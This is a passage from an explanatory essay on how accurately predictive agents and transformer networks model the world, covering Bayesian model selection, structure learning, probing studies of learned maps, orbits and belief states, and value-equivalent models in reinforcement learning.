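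He secures this accuracy by changing what the model must represent accurately. In the earlier paper, a brain could minimise prediction error only if it accurately represented the causes of its input. In the later one, it can accurately represent only the structure of their effects on it. By the later standard, the agent with the misjudged sensor has an accurate model, because the model describes the pattern of readings as well as the true one does. The hidden structure therefore includes everyday facts about rain and sensors, as well as the deep physics that Gładziejewski mentions.

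### What an agent can check from inside

An agent can still find many of its errors by comparing its readings with its model's predictions. For example, the rain agent with the wrong prior can notice that wet readings are rarer than it expects, but only if it counts them. It gives wet and dry readings the same probability, so each has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, and its average surprisal is exactly what it expects despite the error.

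Leftover error also does not show that a model is wrong. Gładziejewski writes in his earlier paper that a model must misrepresent the world to some degree if any prediction error remains. That would be true if the world were perfectly predictable. In the rain example, the matching model misrepresents nothing but still makes errors because the weather and the sensor are random.

The agent can learn more by comparing models, but it can compare only those it has thought of. An example from Gładziejewski's later paper illustrates this, although he uses it to explain something else. He scores three descriptions of the series 0110111001101110 by adding the length of the repeated pattern to the number of digits that don't match the series.

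| Description | Length | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Write out the whole series | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice (not one of his candidates) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The second of the three candidate descriptions is the best, but the series is really the pattern 01101110 repeated twice. An agent that had only those three would correctly choose the second and still be wrong about the rule.

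More data will not lead an agent to the true model if that model is not among those it considers. As data accumulate, Bayesian learning generally settles on whichever available model has the smallest KL divergence from the true source of the data, however large that divergence is. Suppose that wet and dry days strictly alternate, but the agent considers only two models, both of which treat each day as independent. One gives a wet day a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6. Their average surprisals are 0.693 and 0.714 nats, so after a thousand days the evidence favours the first by about 700 million to one. The agent is now practically certain of a model that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, even though it could predict tomorrow's weather perfectly from today's.

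If two wrong models are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose each day independently has a 50% chance of being wet, and the only available models put that chance at 40% and 60%. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each dry day divides them by 1.5. The odds drift at random, and after 10,000 days the agent will usually be almost certain of one model or the other, though both are equally accurate.

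Persistent error that the model cannot explain is a useful warning, but an agent can remove the warning by assuming more noise. Suppose the temperature is 30 degrees by day and 10 at night, and the agent models it as a constant plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Its best estimate is 20 degrees, so it is always wrong by 10. The squared error, weighted by precision, is 10² / 2² = 25, when it should average 1. The agent could look for a missing cause, or it could decide that its thermometer is noisier than it thought. If it raises the standard deviation to 10 degrees, the weighted squared error falls to 1 and no longer indicates a problem.

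The errors still alternate between +10 and −10, however, so an agent that looked for patterns in its errors could discover this one without already having the idea of day and night. But an agent cannot in general confirm that what it treats as noise contains no further pattern, because, as Gładziejewski notes, the length of the shortest program that generates a series is not computable.

An agent's actions also affect which errors it can find. Fisher and Hohwy give the example of someone who makes coffee with boiling water and falsely believes that the temperature makes no difference to the taste. As long as she enjoys the coffee and never tries cooler water, she gets no evidence against her belief. They expect many biases to persist in this way, as optimism does.

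### Where new hypotheses come from

*Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* (Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues, 2022) argues that predictive processing does not yet explain how an agent whose models are all wrong could get a new one. The paper examines a method called model expansion, which gives an agent a fixed number of "spare slots". Each slot is a hypothesis that initially makes only a vague prediction. If a spare slot explains an observation better than any existing concept, the agent starts using the slot and learns what belongs in it.

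The method can work as long as the agent has spare slots. Suppose an agent knows only swans, which weigh about 10 kilograms with a standard deviation of 2, and has a spare slot that gives equal probability to every weight up to 200 kilograms. A 100-kilogram ostrich is 45 standard deviations heavier than the average swan, so it fits the spare slot far better.

Some mistakes never trigger the method, though. Suppose ducks weigh 1 kilogram and geese weigh 4, and the agent has a single concept for both, with an average of 2.5 kilograms and a standard deviation of 1.5. That concept explains each bird's weight about 30 times better than the spare slot, so the agent has no reason to use the slot.

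Rutar and colleagues object mainly that the total number of hypotheses never changes. They count a category as represented if one hypothesis is the most probable explanation of all its members. If the world has more categories than the agent has hypotheses, the agent either uses one hypothesis for two categories, as with the ducks and geese, or has no settled hypothesis for some category. An agent that knew only flamingos, geese and swans and had no spare hypotheses might take an ostrich for any of the three, depending on the light and the distance.

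The proof is correct, but it applies to any finite brain. A defender of fixed models could also reply that a brain doesn't need a separate slot for every category. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, and many new concepts may be new combinations of old features. Rutar and colleagues make a better argument when they observe that people keep acquiring new concepts. Children learn to tell ducks from geese, and people have added concepts such as "neutrino" and "bitcoin" that no earlier generation had.

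Rutar and colleagues list the changes that a full account would have to explain, including adding, removing, merging and splitting variables, and adding or removing causal connections. Bayesian non-parametrics, a family of statistical methods, already lets the number of categories grow with the data. But as far as they know, these methods cannot discover new variables or change causal connections. An agent that thinks rain causes wet readings would have to add a variable and change the causal connections to conclude that damp air causes both.

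Computer scientists have methods for learning causal connections from data, as Rutar and colleagues acknowledge, but an account of when and why people change the structure of their models is still missing. A brain could not try every possibility, since even ten variables can be connected in about four billion billion ways without any variable causing itself, directly or indirectly. Rutar and colleagues suggest some possible triggers, such as an observation that fits no existing variable or a category whose members vary too much, but only as illustrations. A later study, *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning*, uses people's behaviour and pupil size to distinguish changes to a model's structure from adjustments to its existing parameters. Such measurements could help researchers identify when people change their models, but not how they think of the new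 hypothesis.

Rutar and colleagues accept that most new hypotheses may be wrong. This need not be a problem if an agent can test them against its old hypotheses, eventually thinks of a better one, and can get observations that the better hypothesis and the old one predict differently.

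## How accurate the models of artificial agents are

Kiefer and Hohwy could define how far a brain's model diverges from the world, but they could not measure it. Researchers can measure it in artificial agents. They often write the program that generates an agent's input, so they know the true process behind that input, and they can record and alter everything that happens inside the agent.

The comparison is easiest for an agent with an explicit generative model. The simulated agents in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* keep their learned probabilities in tables, so anyone can check them against the grid world the agents explore. Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer learns to predict the next item in a sequence without being given a table of hidden states. To find out what it has learned,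 researchers test its outputs or fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that estimates some fact about the world. They usually report the fit as R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

A good fit shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the outputs change as they should.

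### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks.

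Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned a map. Vafa and colleagues show why with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both. The network trained on random walks got this right only about half the time, and the others did far worse. The researchers also forced detours on the networks and drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the networks were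 "very far from recovering the true street map".

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) probed the internal states of the same networks. In the random-walk network, probes identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for nearly every intersection in Manhattan. They also identified the next intersection for 89% of legal turns.

| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
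|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that researchers could read off reliably | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
| Legal turns for which a probe found the next intersection | 24% | 12% | 89% |

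The random-walk network also uses its map. Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's internal activity to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection one step from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half the trials.

They trace the random-walk network's mistakes to losing track of its position. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger, and the network then favours turns that are legal at that other intersection. Like Gładziejewski's traveller with the perfect map of New York, the network is mostly wrong about its location rather than about the streets.

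This also changes what the earlier test shows. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at an intersection. The network had located both routes correctly in every pair, but 94 pairs still failed the test because the continuations led into long, unusual journeys on which the network later lost track of its location. The conclusion of Vafa and colleagues was therefore too pessimistic for this network. It still looks right for the networks that learned from shortest routes, whose internal maps are poor and whose routes fail after a few detours.

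### Orbits without forces

The taxi network had to predict moves on the same map that researchers looked for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) asked whether a network can learn a law that never appears in its data. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems reached an R² above 0.9999.

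Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network was closer to Kepler's account or Newton's, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its estimates of the force at the other points were poor.

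They then trained it on forces in thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its estimates. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible. Three language models from 2025 also gave mostly poor estimates in a small version of the test, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since appeared.

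Someone who thinks a model need only make the right predictions can accept this, because the network does not observe forces. But on the structural view, the network lacks the relation that explains everything it predicts.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. The network learned only an approximate order, with an R² of about 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

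Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions a network could use. With two positions, a probe recovered the force better (R² of 0.999) than the shape of the ellipse (about 0.9). With a hundred, it recovered the ellipse better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The networks that used more positions also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise.

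So the pressure to predict favoured a Keplerian model, and limiting the network's memory produced a Newtonian one. Neither model is false, because the simulated planets follow ellipses and gravity pulls them. The two models' predictions would differ if a second star passed by and the orbits stopped being elliptical. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to predict better in such new situations, but they did not test this. Their task was also easier than the original one, because their sun always had the same mass. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier network would have had to infer masses too.

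Networks often learn to group states by the moves available in them, rather than learning the full structure. Vafa and colleagues found this in networks that had learned to propose legal moves in the board game Othello more than 99% of the time. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

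The taxi network similarly has similar patterns of activity for intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found in one training run that this grouping appeared before the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart. The grouping also reduces errors when the network mistakes its location, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the real one. Models built around action can therefore be a step towards a more detailed map and remain useful after it develops.

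### When prediction recovers a space

*Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping* (Gornet, 2027), a thesis defended in July 2026, gives a condition under which perfect prediction requires the right map. Gornet starts from the fact that an agent moves at a limited speed. If it takes at most one step per unit of time, two observations made three units apart must come from places no more than three steps apart. The time between observations therefore limits how far apart the places can be, but a long gap doesn't imply a long distance, because the agent may have returned to the same place.

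Gornet argues that if every path of a certain length produces a different series of observations, any model that generates those series must have states connected in the same way as the places in the real space. Individual places can still look alike. For example, suppose an agent walks clockwise round a ring of six rooms whose colours alternate between red and blue. It can predict every colour with a model of two rooms. If somebody paints one red room green, each starting room produces a different series of four colours. A perfect predictor must then distinguish all six rooms, although three are the same blue.

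Gornet also trained a network to predict future views from past ones in a simulated natural environment. The network's internal states came to reflect how close places were to each other rather than how similar they looked, and the network distinguished places that looked identical. He applies the same approach to a two-legged robot, where the space consists of the body's possible configurations.

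This is the best case for hoping that prediction leads to the truth, and the condition shows how much this depends on the observations. In Gornet's basic setting, each place always produces the same observation, but a noisy sensor like the rain agent's can give different observations of the same state.

### Beliefs about hidden states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked in small transformers for Bayesian beliefs about hidden states. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions.

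A belief about two hidden states is a point on a line, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. In one process that Shai and colleagues used, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal in this triangle. A linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the same fitting procedure put every point near the centre, so the fitting had not created the pattern.

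The networks also kept information that did not yet affect the next prediction. In another process, two random bits come first, and the third bit is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network that stored only the odds for the next bit would lose the first bit before it could be used to predict the third. Distances between the networks' internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit forecasts.

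This is good evidence that networks trained on the next symbol learn about the longer future, but weaker evidence that they represent the causes that produced their data. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary networks on some sequences that no model with finitely many hidden states can generate. The networks' activity matched beliefs in a compact model with a different mathematical form, such as one based on a single quantum bit. The activity seems to follow the smallest model that predicts well, whatever produced the sequence. A network trained only on the rain agent's readings would therefore have to learn that 26% of them are wet, but would not need to represent rain.

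Networks also seem biased toward dividing the world into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into a single stream of symbols. Beliefs about the whole would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about the parts need only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks ended up using about ten, although nothing in the symbols marked the parts. When the processes were not really separable, networks still treated them as separate at first. This made their models simpler than the world and less accurate, and they added the missing dimensions only later.

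*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. A transformer trained on the behaviour of two interacting agents represented beliefs about each agent separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent, its predictions moved almost all the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief, though this did not work for every process they tried. They also proved that *any* joint process of this kind can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so a successful two-agent description cannot by itself establish that the data came from two agents.

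The networks described above learned only from artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, probes recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and changing the internal beliefs changed the predictions accordingly.

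The final predictions were less impressive than the beliefs. For one of the language models, they were typically about as accurate as those of a method that uses only the last four or so letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the networks contained more information than reached the output, so testing only the outputs would have underestimated what the language models had inferred. They had chosen processes that the language models could predict well, so the results don't show how often such beliefs form.

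Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a language model for groups of internal features arranged like beliefs and found 13 candidates. But such an arrangement can also arise by accident, without helping the network predict anything, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way to produce text with a known hidden state. A hidden variable moves around a ring of states and steers a language model as it writes, so researchers can compare a second network's beliefs with those of an ideal reader.

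### Models that only need the right values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring high rewards over time. A model can be good enough for this without predicting the agent's observations at all. The *value* of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it under a given policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Agents often calculate values by repeating an update. For an action a in state s, the update is

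r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, v(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v. Suppose a building has rooms worth 0, 5 and 10 points, and a certain door leads to the 0-point room or the 10-point room with equal probability. A model in which the door always leads to the 5-point room gives the door the correct value. But it predicts very poorly, because it gives both real outcomes a probability of zero, which makes their surprisal infinite.

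An agent with limited memory can save space by not modeling what makes no difference to its task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also stresses. Grimm argues that the principle helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go using a model it had learned itself.

The accuracy the standard requires depends on the two sets. Let v be 1 for one state and 0 for all others. The sum in the update then reduces to γ times the probability of reaching that state. A model that gives the right rewards and the right updates for every such function and every action must therefore have all the transition probabilities right. This agrees with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, in which more varied goals require a more accurate model.

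A model that met only the weak version of the standard can fail badly when the goal changes. If a robot needs at least 8 points to recharge its battery, the door gives it an even chance of getting them, but the model puts that chance at zero.

Learned state merging has a similar weakness. A network can learn to give similar internal descriptions to camera images that come with similar rewards and lead to similar futures, which is an approximate form of bisimulation with rewards. A car that learns to drive this way can ignore the clouds. If its owner then wants it to plan when to charge from its solar panels, it has discarded the information about clouds that it needs. A model that also had to predict the camera's images would have kept that information.

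Planning can also mislead an agent. A model that is accurate for the policies it was built for may be badly wrong about others, and an agent that searches for the best plan will find plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, the figure rises to about 3.9. A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and actual value, even though the model is no less accurate.

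If an agent overestimates a plan and can safely try it, the result will expose the error. Tschantz and colleagues' simulated bacterium underestimated running, so it never tried it. Overestimates therefore tend to be corrected, unless a single trial is disastrous, while underestimates tend to persist.

### Whether a model needs action to be grounded

Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* (2024) that generative AI systems that learn from a fixed collection of text or images lack the basis for genuine understanding, because they never test what they learn by acting. An organism learns its model while controlling its own body and surroundings to stay alive. The model has to capture the effects of the organism's actions, and each action tests it.

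Part of this is right, since you can't always tell from watching alone which of two things causes the other. But a dataset can include the results of other people's actions. The taxi networks took no actions themselves, yet the one trained on random walks learned a usable map. The variety of the recorded actions may have mattered more than who performed them. The comparison isn't clean, because there were 91 million random walks and only 31 million altered shortest routes, but the maps differed greatly in quality.

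Many language models now also act, for instance by running programs and reading the results, so "passive" no longer describes them all. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that these systems don't act to keep themselves alive, so their models mean nothing to them. That may be true, but it is a claim about meaning, and a network can model Manhattan's streets accurately without having any stake in the city.

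### Trusting an agent outside its training conditions

On ordinary routes, the network trained on shortest routes was as reliable as the one trained on random walks. But random detours at only one turn in a hundred made almost a third of the first network's routes fail. High accuracy in familiar conditions is therefore poor evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar ones, even when the change seems small.

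An accurate internal map is better evidence, but it isn't a guarantee either. The random-walk network most often lost track of its position when it had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of its training data and 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout, the share of journeys in that test without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A smaller network lost track only a third as often, although its map was no better. Anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent would need to know both how good its map is and how reliably it uses it.

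An agent's own mistakes can also take it into conditions its training did not cover. Liu and colleagues' first networks learned from exact positions and then had to continue orbits from their own slightly wrong predictions. The errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the networks learned to recover from imperfect input. An agent that acts in the world faces the same problem, so its training and tests should both include the situations that follow its mistakes.

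For the taxi network, researchers knew that the correct model was a street map, and they could see the position signal weaken before an illegal turn. A similar signal might serve as a warning in other systems, but only where somebody knows what to look for. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary language, so evaluators of language models have to rely more on deliberately unusual tests of behaviour, and they have less reason to trust a model in conditions those tests don't cover.
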